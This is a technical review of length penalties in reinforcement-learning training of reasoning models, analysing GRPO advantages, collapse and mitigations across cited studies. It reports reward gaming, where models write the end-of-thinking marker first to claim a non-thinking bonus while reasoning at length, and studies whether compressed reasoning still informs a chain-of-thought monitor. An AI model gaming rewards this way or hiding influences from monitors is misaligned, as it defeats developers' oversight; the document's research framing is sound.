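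When every answer in a group is right, the update favours the shortest one, which is often what the developer wants. If they are all wrong, it still favours the shortest, and the longest attempt gets the lowest advantage even if it came closest to a solution. A gated length term, which applies only to right answers, prevents this because all wrong answers then earn the same reward. It still favours shorter answers when all of them are right.

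When all responses in a group earn the same task reward, the group contributes nothing to the update unless there is also a length term. Normalization then scales the differences in length reward to the same spread of advantages as in any other group. Adding a length term with a weight of 0.003 can therefore change training more than raising the weight from 0.003 to 0.3.

For a rough estimate, suppose 40% of groups are uniform, 60% contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and lengths vary as in the first example. In the uniform groups, a response one standard deviation longer than average loses 1 point of advantage because of its length. In the mixed groups, it loses about 0.08 with a weight of 0.3 and 0.0008 with a weight of 0.003. Averaged over all groups, the loss is 0.45 with the larger weight and 0.40 with the smaller, so dividing the weight by 100 reduces the pressure to be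 brief by only about 11%.

### Why a right answer can get a negative advantage

A length penalty can also turn the update against a right answer, even when that answer earns more than every wrong one. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a reward that subtracts a fixed amount per token from right answers and gives wrong answers 0. Let p be the share of right answers in the group and q the average penalty on those answers. A right answer that is k times as long as the average right answer earns 1 − qk, and the group's mean reward is p(1 − q). Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage is therefore

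A = (1 − p) − q(k − p)

Suppose that seven of eight answers are right, the average penalty is 0.3, and one right answer is twice the average length. That answer gets a reward of 0.4, but the group's mean is 0.61, so its advantage is about −0.21 and the update makes it less likely even though it is right. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantage but not its sign.

The advantage turns negative when k exceeds p + (1 − p) / q. The next table gives that threshold as a multiple of the average length of the right answers:

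| Share of right answers | Average penalty 0.3 | Average penalty 0.1 | Average penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 7/8 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 13.4 |
| 15/16 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A smaller weight on the length penalty protects long correct answers only if the group also contains wrong ones. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so when every answer is correct, a linear penalty gives every longer-than-average answer a negative advantage at any weight. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proves a similar result for its own multiplicative reward. Even with a very small penalty, the share of correct answers with positive advantages fell as the share of correct answers in the group rose.

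Peng and colleagues attribute the problem to a "diluted" baseline. Their formula compares a right answer's length with p times the average length of the right answers, which is less than that average. They conclude that wrong answers cause GRPO to penalize right ones too heavily, especially early in training, when few answers are right.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The same formula can be written as

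A = (1 − p)(1 − q) − q(k − 1)

For a right answer of average length, k is 1 and the second part is zero. Its advantage is then (1 − p)(1 − q), which is positive whenever the group contains a wrong answer and the average penalty is below 1. In the example above, this advantage is 0.09. Wrong answers lower the length baseline, but they lower the correctness baseline more. If all the right answers have the same length, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the factor 1 − q, so their advantages are the same as they would be without a penalty.

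The second part, q(k − 1), is the extra penalty for being longer than the other right answers. It doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong, so it stays the same as the model improves, while the first part shrinks. For a given average penalty, long right answers are therefore at greatest risk when nearly every answer is right, the opposite of what the dilution argument implies.

Peng and colleagues also argue that a fixed penalty per token is too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones. The first half is plausible, since hard problems need longer answers and so incur larger penalties. Their own results count against the second half. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with GRPO and a linear length penalty on 2,470 competition problems. One was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and the other, DeepScaleR, had already received further reinforcement learning. The table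 shows each model before and after training, from the easiest benchmark to the hardest:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek accuracy (%) | DeepSeek tokens | DeepScaleR accuracy (%) | DeepScaleR tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.2 → 76.1 | 1,683 → 421 | 86.9 → 77.2 | 1,700 → 224 |
| MATH-500 | 85.0 → 84.3 | 4,662 → 3,069 | 90.1 → 89.1 | 3,093 → 2,036 |
| AMC 2023 | 71.8 → 74.5 | 7,945 → 5,336 | 81.7 → 79.4 | 4,993 → 3,226 |
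| AIME 2025 | 21.9 → 23.3 | 12,158 → 10,160 | 31.1 → 27.5 | 8,301 → 6,437 |

The penalty cut 75% and 87% of the tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but only 16% and 22% on the AIME. Accuracy also fell most on GSM8K. This pattern fits a length term that acts at full strength on problems the model nearly always solves. Answers to easy problems may also contain more text that can be cut, but that wouldn't explain the lost accuracy.

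Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRPO* that negative advantages for right answers are the root cause of the accuracy loss under length penalties. Their main example has three right answers, of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and three wrong ones. Without a penalty, each right answer has an advantage of 1. With Arora and Zanette's penalty, the right answers get rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantage of the longest drops to −0.18. The paper gives −0.17 because it uses the sample standard deviation, while the figures here use the population standard deviation.

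This example uses an unusually strong penalty, with a coefficient α of 1, whereas the paper's experiments used values up to 0.4. With α = 0.4, the longest correct answer would keep an advantage of about 0.69.

The paper's second example, with settings closer to those used in practice, applies six published length rewards to a group of eight right and two wrong answers. Each reward gives at least one right answer a negative advantage. Under Arora and Zanette's reward, only the longest right answer has a negative advantage, of −0.02. Under HAPO, which compares each response with the shortest right answer found so far, six of the eight right answers have slightly negative advantages. The Arora and Zanette calculation doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so subtracting an average is enough to reverse the sign.

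If a model finds both long and short right answers to the same problem, the length penalty is meant to shift probability towards the short ones, so a negative advantage for a long right answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The negative advantage does harm when the long answer contains a check or a method that the model needs for harder problems. The training results in *DRPO* don't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the advantage changing sign, because the paper's alternative also replaces the GRPO objective.

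### The Kimi penalty with and without division

*Kimi k1.5* subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weight of its length penalty never cancels. In GRPO the same penalty behaves differently. The table applies the Kimi rule, with a weight of 0.2, to the four wrong answers from the start of this section:

| Tokens | Length term before weighting | Advantage, mean subtracted only | Advantage in GRPO |
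|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.82 |
| 2,000 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.82 |
| 3,000 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | −0.50 | −0.07 | −1.63 |

In Moonshot AI's algorithm, these advantages are small compared with those in a mixed group. If the two longest answers had been right, the four advantages would have been between 0.43 and 0.50 in size. GRPO makes the small advantages about 24 times as large, and the factor would be even greater with a smaller weight. A developer who copies both the formula and the weight from a system like Moonshot AI's into GRPO therefore gets a much stronger penalty on problems that the model never solves.

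Moonshot AI's choice of training problems would increase the difference. It sampled problems in proportion to their failure rate, so the model most often saw the ones it never solved. In GRPO with the Kimi penalty, each group of all-wrong answers would favour the shorter ones at full strength.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that training collapsed with the Kimi penalty and GRPO. The paper attributes the collapse to the additive form of the penalty, which applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. The division by the standard deviation is another possible cause, and the paper includes no run with the penalty but without that division.

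Even without the division, subtracting the mean has a side effect on the Kimi rule, because the shortest and longest rollouts set the length scale for the whole group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one response's reward depends on the others, subtracting the group mean favours responses that lower the rewards of the rest. The paper studies rewards for varied answers, but its theorem covers any reward that, like the Kimi rule, treats the other responses in the group alike.

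In the earlier example, the 50-token guess shares a group with right answers of 5,000, 5,500 and 6,000 tokens. The guess stretches the length scale, which lowers the sum of the right answers' length terms from 0 to −1.25. With a weight of 0.2, this lowers the group's mean reward by 0.06 and raises the guess's advantage from −0.75 to −0.69. The guess is still strongly discouraged, but slightly less than if it had not changed the other rewards.

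## What goes wrong when shorter responses pay: premature truncation and collapse

A length penalty may lower a model's accuracy on hard problems by only a few points, or it may reduce every response to nine tokens and accuracy to zero. Between these extremes, models guess or drop the separate section in which they reason. The severity depends on the reward, but also on the training problems, the algorithm and how long training lasts.

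### Accuracy lost on hard and easy problems

One would expect a length penalty to do most harm on hard problems, which need the longest reasoning. Ling and colleagues found this pattern when they increased α, the strength of their powered penalty, for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

| Penalty strength | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
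|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6% | 1,629 | 92.4% | 4,141 | 54.7% | 12,816 |
| α = 8 | 91.9% | 139 | 88.5% | 1,362 | 50.7% | 9,618 |
| α = 10 | 87.6% | 133 | 78.9% | 816 | 42.3% | 7,242 |

With α = 8, the model used 91% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost less than a point of accuracy, but it lost about four points on each of the harder tests. A developer who tested only grade-school problems would have missed these larger losses. With α = 10, accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell more than 12 points below the original model's.

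The linear penalty that Peng and colleagues tested reduced accuracy more on easy problems than on hard ones. DeepScaleR lost almost 10 points on GSM8K, where its responses shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224, but fewer than 4 on the AIME. Two other methods in the same study shortened the GSM8K responses to 785 and 672 tokens and kept accuracy within half a point of the original. The model could therefore solve GSM8K problems about as well with less than half its original tokens, and the damage came from cutting further.

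Short responses don't fully explain the loss, though. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 421 tokens on GSM8K and scored 76.1% after training with the linear penalty, but averaged 411 tokens and scored 86.3% after training with the powered penalty at α = 5. Ling and colleagues, who used the powered penalty, trained on GSM8K problems, so their model could learn which steps such problems need. Peng and colleagues trained on competition problems, and their model may have carried its shorter responses over to GSM8K without having practiced on similar problems. The penalties and algorithms also differed, so the choice of training problems is only a likely cause.

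The measured loss also depends on the test's token limit. Wu and colleagues trained the same model with each of four length rewards and tested it with limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. Kimi's penalty was the most damaging of the four, yet it did best at 2,000 tokens. It did poorly at 32,000 because the model no longer made good use of the extra tokens.

### Guessing and missing reasoning

Reasoning models normally write a marked thinking section before answering. After training with the powered penalty, only 26 of 1,319 GSM8K responses had a thinking section, compared with 162 of 500 on MATH-500 and all 30 on the AIME. Ling and colleagues concluded that the model could tell when a question was simple enough to answer without thinking.

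A response can lose a section and still contain the reasoning. In the paper's example, the response shrinks from 265 tokens to 54 but keeps both steps of the arithmetic, because the original solved the problem twice, once in the thinking section and again in the answer.

Models can also move long reasoning into the answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn when to skip the thinking section. Developers often encourage skipping by giving a higher reward for a correct answer without a thinking section, for example 2 points instead of 1. To assign the reward, a program usually checks whether the response opens with the marker that ends the thinking section. Some models learned to write that marker first and then reason at length. After its first stage of training, one such model, AutoThink, averaged 10,845 tokens in its supposedly non-thinking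 responses on the 2024 AIME, nearly as many as the 11,976 in its thinking responses.

AutoThink gave a bonus for skipping the thinking section, not for using fewer tokens. But a length penalty that counts only the tokens in that section has the same loophole, because a model can reduce the penalty by reasoning in the answer instead.

A model benefits from dropping its reasoning altogether when a guess is likely to be right. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to pick the better of two research ideas and rewarded for the right choice and the right format. Late in training, responses suddenly grew and the reward fell sharply. Length then dropped to nine tokens, just enough for the format and the choice, and the reward recovered. Even a random choice between two ideas is right half the time. The reward apparently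 had no length term, so a sudden drop in length doesn't prove that a length penalty caused it.

### Kimi's penalty from the start of training

Moonshot AI trained without a length penalty at first because its early experiments suggested that the penalty slowed learning. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, tested what happens without that delay. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on logic puzzles, with the Kimi penalty at weights of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. They report that responses rapidly became very short. They then used a weight of 1 in three published set-ups for training on mathematics:

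| Set-up | Accuracy without penalty | Final length | Accuracy with Kimi penalty | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79% | 2,632 | 9% | 33 |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2% | 3,072 | 0% | 9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0% | 840 | 0% | 8 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2% | 791 | 0.1% | 9 |

The logic scores are close to those expected from random guessing. Each person in these puzzles either always lies or always tells the truth, so a puzzle with n people has 2^n possible answers. The model solved 21% of puzzles with two people, 13% with four and 3% with eight, while random guessing would solve 25%, 6% and 0.4%. The model's scores of zero on competition mathematics are also consistent with guessing, which almost never works there.

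Even with a weight of 1, the reward never ranked a wrong answer above a right one, but this helps only while the model still produces right answers. When every rollout in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, so training favors shorter responses, which makes right answers even rarer. This would explain why the models didn't recover, although Yuan and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

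They think the penalty discourages exploration because long wrong answers lose the most reward. On the logic puzzles, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a combined measure of variety in meaning, vocabulary and grammar fell gradually over the first pass through the data. They preserved variety when they penalized only right answers and tolerated small differences in length. Shorter responses also have less room to vary, so the collapse may have partly caused the loss of variety.

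Group normalization can't be the whole cause. The logic runs used REINFORCE++, which normalizes advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group, so a weight of 0.01 would cancel out only if the answers in the batch were all correct or all wrong.

Two length terms that treat all wrong answers alike did less damage. In the DeepScaleR set-up, Arora and Zanette's standardized penalty lowered average accuracy from 47.2% to 35.5%, even with the best of four coefficients. A version of ThinkPrune lowered it from 47.2% to 45.8%.

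These results support Moonshot AI's decision to delay the length penalty until the model had learned to reason. They don't show that timing was decisive, because no run introduced the same penalty later. The DeepScaleR setup also started from a distilled model that could already reason at length, and it collapsed as completely as the others.

### An experiment with the weight on wrong answers

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* blames collapse on penalties that apply to wrong answers. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps, on about 15,000 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts each. The training updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Apart from a point for correct format, the printed reward is

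- right answer: 1 + 0.3 × (1 − ℓ / L)
- wrong answer: −β × (1 − ℓ / L)

where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the limit of 8,192. The bonus for short right answers stayed the same in every run, and only β, the weight on wrong answers, changed. There were two runs with β = 0, from different random seeds, and one with each other value. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average response length. The untrained model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

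| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
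| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

All three runs with a non-zero weight collapsed after step 400, as did one of the two with a weight of zero. Until then, all five runs looked successful and showed no sign of collapse, with responses up to half as long and accuracy within about two points of the start.

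The run that did not collapse on MATH-500 still lost much of its accuracy on harder tests. Its accuracy fell from 30% to 10% on the 2025 AIME, a loss of six problems, and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems. On OlympiadBench, it did hardly better than three collapsed runs with other length rewards, which scored between 30% and 33%.

### What caused the collapses

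*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* gives two reasons why a penalty on long wrong answers leads to collapse. The first is that in groups with both right and wrong answers, the penalty pushes length down slightly at every step, and the effect accumulates. The second is that in groups where every answer is wrong, the advantages can grow without limit as the lengths converge.

The printed reward doesn't match this theory. For a wrong answer, −β × (1 − ℓ / L) is lowest when the answer is short and rises to 0 as its length approaches the limit L, so it favours long wrong answers, as the cosine reward does. The theory instead uses a reward of −βℓ, which favours short ones. The formula could be a misprint, but the paper repeats it in its list of exact rewards.

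The results fit the printed formula better than the theory. Among the three non-zero weights, responses at steps 200, 400 and 600 were longest with β = 0.10 and shortest with β = 0.01. One would expect that order if the term rewarded length, but with one run per weight, it could also be chance.

The same list gives the formulas for three other rewards that collapsed:

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answers favoured | MATH-500 at step 1,200 |
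|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty | 1 − 0.3 × ℓ / L | −0.3 × ℓ / L | Short | 68.0%, 561 tokens |
| GRPO-LEAD | e^(−ℓ / L) | −1 | Neither | 55.8%, 1,005 tokens |
| ReCut | 1 / length | −1 / length | Long | 65.6%, 943 tokens |

Of these, only the uniform penalty favours short wrong answers. GRPO-LEAD also collapsed, although it gives every wrong answer the same reward. The paper still counts it among the methods that penalize the length of wrong answers. ReCut has a different weakness, which is that being right adds little to the reward for a long answer. At 5,000 tokens, a right answer earns only 0.0004 more than a wrong one, while shortening the right answer to 500 tokens adds 0.0018.

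The claim that advantages can grow without limit is also wrong, because group normalization caps them. The proof considers two wrong answers and lets the spread in their lengths shrink towards zero while treating the difference between those lengths as fixed. But with two answers, the spread is always half the difference, so they shrink together.

The steady pressure in mixed groups is tiny. With a typical standard deviation of 0.45, a weight of 0.01 changes a wrong answer's advantage by at most 0.02 over the whole range of lengths, whereas the bonus for short right answers changes a right answer's advantage by up to 0.67. If small pressures accumulate into a collapse, the bonus should cause one sooner.

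Every collapsed run in these tables rewarded short correct answers more than long ones. That bonus has its full effect when every answer in a group is correct, because its weight cancels out. Such groups were probably much more common than all-wrong groups in this experiment, since the model started with 88.8% accuracy on MATH-500. By the paper's estimate, a model that solves a problem 20% of the time gets all 16 answers wrong in only 2.8% of groups.

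Two other studies suggest that rewarding short right answers can by itself cause problems. In one, Ling and colleagues tried GRPO with their penalty, which gives every wrong answer 0, but abandoned the combination because length fell very rapidly and training optimized length instead of accuracy. They attributed this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards when every answer is right.

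In a more direct test, Wu and colleagues left every wrong answer out of the updates, so the reward depended only on whether a right answer fit within 4,000 tokens. After about 400 steps, the model's word choices became far more random and its responses collapsed.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* recognizes this route to collapse, but treats it as secondary and random. Its experiment doesn't show which of the two causes matters more, because every run that varied β also had the bonus for short right answers. If four of the five runs had been bound to collapse regardless of β, there would still have been a 40% chance that the run that didn't collapse was one of the two with β = 0. The paper also reports collapse in all 8 methods that penalize wrong answers by length and in 1 of 6 others, a total of 14 methods, although it describes 11 configurations.

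A better test would remove the bonus for short right answers, penalize long wrong answers at several weights, and repeat each run with several seeds. The runs with Kimi's penalty suggest that penalizing long wrong answers may well be harmful, but this experiment doesn't establish that it is the main cause of collapse or that any non-zero weight is enough to cause it.

### The case against the training algorithm

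In *DLER*, Liu and colleagues blame the lost accuracy on poor optimization, not on the length penalty. They identify three faults in ordinary GRPO, and each change in their recipe corrects one.

The first fault is noise in the advantages. When the researchers lowered the cut-off from 16,000 tokens to 4,000, the average variance of the advantages for each problem rose from 0.29 to 0.40. They argue that dividing by the group's standard deviation then biases the advantages, so they switched to the batch's.

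The second is in the clipping rule, which blocks updates that would change a token's probability too much. The rule affected only about 1% of tokens, but these included many of the transitional words that begin a new line of reasoning. Without those updates, the model's choices narrowed and it explored less. Raising the upper clipping limit reversed this.

The third is the large share of groups with uniform rewards. Discarding these groups let the model use more of its token allowance. Response length fell quickly at first, then rose again towards the limit.

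With all three corrections, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average response across five benchmarks fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose slightly on each. This is the best evidence that responses can be cut severely without losing accuracy. Liu and colleagues then tried three other length rewards with the corrected algorithm. Some gave shorter responses and others higher accuracy, but none improved on the cut-off on both.

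These results don't show that every length penalty is safe. A hard cut-off never rewards a short wrong answer, and the comparison didn't include Kimi's rule or a uniform penalty. The recipe also lowered the stronger Nemotron model's AIME score by about 3 points. The researchers recovered those points by adding the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled down, to the original model. But the merged model also wrote longer AIME responses, 5,013 tokens instead of 3,867, so the tight limit may have caused some of the loss.

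The choice of training problems can cause collapse even with a hard cut-off. Wu and colleagues divided their problems by whether the model solved them in more than half of eight attempts. Training only on the harder problems made responses collapse and accuracy fall, while training on the easier ones was stable and gave similar accuracy on the 2025 AIME. This counts against the view in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that rewards with a threshold are immune to collapse.

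Wu and colleagues say that a length penalty on wrong answers dominated training on the hard problems. This can't be right as stated, because their reward gives every wrong answer 0, whatever its length. Their other explanation is more plausible. Right answers within the limit were rare, so the model learned from a few short examples, and group normalization gave each of them a large advantage.

### Whether there is a best length

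Even a perfectly optimized model may need some minimum amount of reasoning. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with different length controls and strengths but otherwise matched settings. In many cases, accuracy rose with average length and then levelled off or fell, in both mathematics and programming.

On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens when trained with a length penalty, and 19.5% using more than 12,000 tokens without one. But Qwen3-1.7B did as well or slightly better without a penalty.

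Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. It was right more often as reasoning got longer, even where the accuracy of individual answers levelled off or fell. Long reasoning scattered the other answers more widely. In most of the settings they examined closely, very short reasoning also scattered the answers, and the most common one was right less often. Taking a majority vote over several short responses therefore wouldn't fully repair premature truncation.

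The Qwen3-4B-Base result complicates the idea that developers must wait for a model to learn to reason before penalizing length, because the model started without reasoning training and still benefited on the AIME. Its penalty was

−β × length × max(accuracy on the problem, 1 / G)

where G is the number of rollouts in the group. It applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, but it is weak on problems that the model rarely solves. Kimi's penalty makes no such allowance. What the penalty does on unsolved problems may therefore matter as much as when it starts.

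### Whether short reasoning still informs a monitor

People and other models can check a model's reasoning for unwanted influences on its answers. A length penalty could remove evidence of those influences even when accuracy does not fall. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), using three reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on competition mathematics problems with a hard cut-off, Kimi's penalty and L1's target lengths.

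None of these models collapsed to a few tokens, even when Kimi's penalty applied from the start. But the researchers chose checkpoints by their accuracy on the 2022 AIME, so a later collapse could have gone unnoticed.

Their first test measured faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning on one question helps another model predict the answer to a similar question. If a_no is the predictor's accuracy without the reasoning and a_cot its accuracy with it, the score is

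(a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

A predictor that improves from 60% to 70% has made a quarter of the possible gain, so the score is 25%. The questions covered medical, financial and moral decisions.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Kimi's penalty shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 75% and lowered its score from 32.7% to 23.0%. The same penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, to about 350 tokens, and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

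Inconsistent answers, rather than missing text, were the main cause of the changes in faithfulness. When a model gives different answers to the same question, no explanation can make its answers fully predictable. Changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and more weakly with changes in length (0.46).

On a diabetes task, for example, Olmo3-7B originally based its answers almost entirely on a patient's glucose level. After training with L1, its reasoning still treated raised glucose as the main risk, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably. Its faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

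The second test measured monitorability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue that could sway the answer, such as the user's political views or a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong diagnosis. A monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then read only the reasoning and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. They found that the shortened reasoning mentioned such influences about as often as before, although monitorability could fall under very heavy compression. Where it fell, the drop correlated with the proportion of reasoning removed, not the number of tokens left.

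A model can mention a cue in one sentence, which may be why these mentions usually remained in the shorter responses. The training problems also contained no such cues, so the models had no chance to learn that omitting the mentions would save tokens.

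## Ways to keep correctness ahead of length, and how well they work

Some methods change the reward, and others change how the training algorithm turns rewards into advantages. Most preserve more accuracy than a plain length penalty does, but with nearly all of them, length still determines the update when every answer in a group is correct.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

If short wrong answers earn a length reward, the model gains by giving up early on problems it can't solve. A gated length term removes this incentive. Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, added a gate to their experiment with a 4,000-token limit, so that a response earned the extra point for staying within the limit only if its answer was right.

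Suppose again that an answer has probability a of being right if the response runs over the limit and probability b if it stays within it. With a length weight of w, the expected reward is now

- over the limit: a
- within the limit: b × (1 + w)

Suppose a long response has a 50% chance of being correct and a short one has a 20% chance, and that a correct answer and the bonus for a short response are each worth 1. If only correct responses can receive the bonus, the long response earns 0.5 on average and the short one 0.4, so the model does better by reasoning for longer. If incorrect responses could receive it too, the short response would average 1.2.

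The formula doesn't support Liu and colleagues' claim that the gate forces the model to maximize the more important reward first. At equal weights, a short response still earns more than a long one whenever it keeps more than half of the long one's accuracy. With a length weight of 0.25, it has to keep more than 80%. The weight also had a more regular effect in the gated runs, where the share of responses over the limit rose steadily as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25.

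The table shows the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at equal weights. "Over" is the percentage of responses longer than 4,000 tokens.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME over | AMC accuracy | AMC over | Olympiad accuracy | Olympiad over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% | 82.9% | 57.2% | 58.2% | 60.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 0.6% | 60.2% | 1.1% |
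| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 82.9% | 8.6% | 59.1% | 10.3% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 0.3% | 59.7% | 0.4% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 85.9% | 3.8% | 60.8% | 6.2% |

With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on the AIME but lowered it by about a point on the other two benchmarks. With GDPO, it raised accuracy on all three, and the AIME score was higher than the original model's. The AIME gain over ungated GDPO was 4.6 points, which is only about one and a half problems, and some of it may come from the longer responses that the gate allowed.

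Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, compared gated and ungated length rewards more directly. Their method, JET, creates short rollouts by cutting a full response off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its reasoning and prompting the model to answer at once. Each group has three full responses and nine shortened ones. The results below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

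| Length reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| None | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Right answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| All answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

The gated reward was better on both measures. Oddly, rewarding short wrong answers made responses longer than using no length reward, whereas applying Kimi's penalty from the start made response length collapse. Han and colleagues suggest that short wrong answers and long right ones received similar rewards, which weakened the pressure to shorten right answers, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

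Other settings also had large and irregular effects. When the researchers kept the gate but raised the length weight from 1 to 1.5 and the correctness weight from 0.9 to 1, accuracy was 60.3% and the average response was 4,482 tokens, almost the same as without the gate. The comparison therefore favours gating but gives little indication of how large the benefit is.

A gate doesn't help when every answer in a group is right, which may be why one of the two correct-only runs in the previous section collapsed.

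### Delaying the penalty and tolerating small differences

The lazy penalty adds two conditions to the gate. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, a later version of their study of collapse under Kimi's penalty, apply the length term only when

- the answer is right, and they compare its length only with other right answers in the group
- the response is longer than the shortest right answer by more than a set tolerance
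- the accuracy of the current batch is no more than a set margin below the best so far

Right answers within the tolerance of the shortest right answer receive a length term of 0.5. Longer ones receive Kimi's λ, calculated from the lengths of the shortest and longest right answers. With a tolerance of 200 tokens, right answers of 1,000, 1,150, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens receive 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

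Unlike Kimi's rule, this one stops rewarding brevity once all the right answers in a group are within 200 tokens of the shortest. The cutoff is abrupt, though. If a group's only right answers are 1,000 and 1,200 tokens long, both get a length term of 0.5, but one more token on the longer answer lowers its term to −0.5.

The accuracy condition is meant to delay the penalty until the model has learned to solve the problems, but it only checks whether accuracy has fallen. In the first batch, current accuracy is also the best so far, so the condition holds even if that accuracy is low. In practice, the penalty was often off early in training because accuracy fluctuated.

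Yuan and colleagues also tested Kimi's penalty in a separate stage after ordinary training. The table gives accuracy and final response length:

| Set-up | No length term | Kimi penalty in a later stage | Lazy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79%, 2,632 tokens | 82%, 763 | 93%, 535 |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2%, 3,072 | 46.8%, 1,678 | 48.0%, 1,700 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0%, 840 | 43.3%, 621 | 42.9%, 670 |
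| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2%, 791 | 42.8%, 601 | 43.9%, 620 |

Kimi's length penalty caused a collapse in all four set-ups when the researchers applied it from the start of training, but it lowered scores by at most 0.4 points when they applied it in a later stage. This is the best evidence that Moonshot AI was right to delay its penalty.

The lazy penalty's main advantage over a separate stage is that it saves compute by shortening responses during the main training run. The average number of tokens per response over that run fell by 40% on the logic puzzles and by 11% to 33% in mathematics. The 14-point gain in accuracy on the logic puzzles did not carry over to mathematics.

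Yuan and colleagues tested the conditions separately only on the logic puzzles. The gate alone prevented the most rapid collapse, and accuracy was highest with all three conditions. Tolerances of 100, 200 and 300 tokens gave similar accuracy, while a tolerance of zero gave the shortest responses but lower accuracy. Applying the penalty at all times also gave shorter responses and lower accuracy.

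### Adjusting the penalty during training

A fixed penalty can be too strong on problems the model hasn't learned to solve. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) penalizes length only on the problems the model currently solves most often. Its method, GRPO-λ, ranks the groups in each batch by their share of correct answers. The top 20% get Arora and Zanette's standardized penalty, and the rest get the plain reward of 1 or 0.

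The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on problems that it solved in two to six of eight attempts. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks in mathematics and science:

| Training | Average accuracy | Tokens relative to original | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.9% | 100% | 74.1% |
| Penalty on all groups, before collapse | 81.9% | 55% | 71.9% |
| Penalty on all groups, same steps as GRPO-λ | 68.5% | 10% | 32.1% |
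| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 53% | 74.4% |

When the penalty applied to every group, accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps, whereas GRPO-λ was still stable at step 100. Stopping the simpler run in time would have saved almost as many tokens as GRPO-λ, but with accuracy 1.5 points lower.

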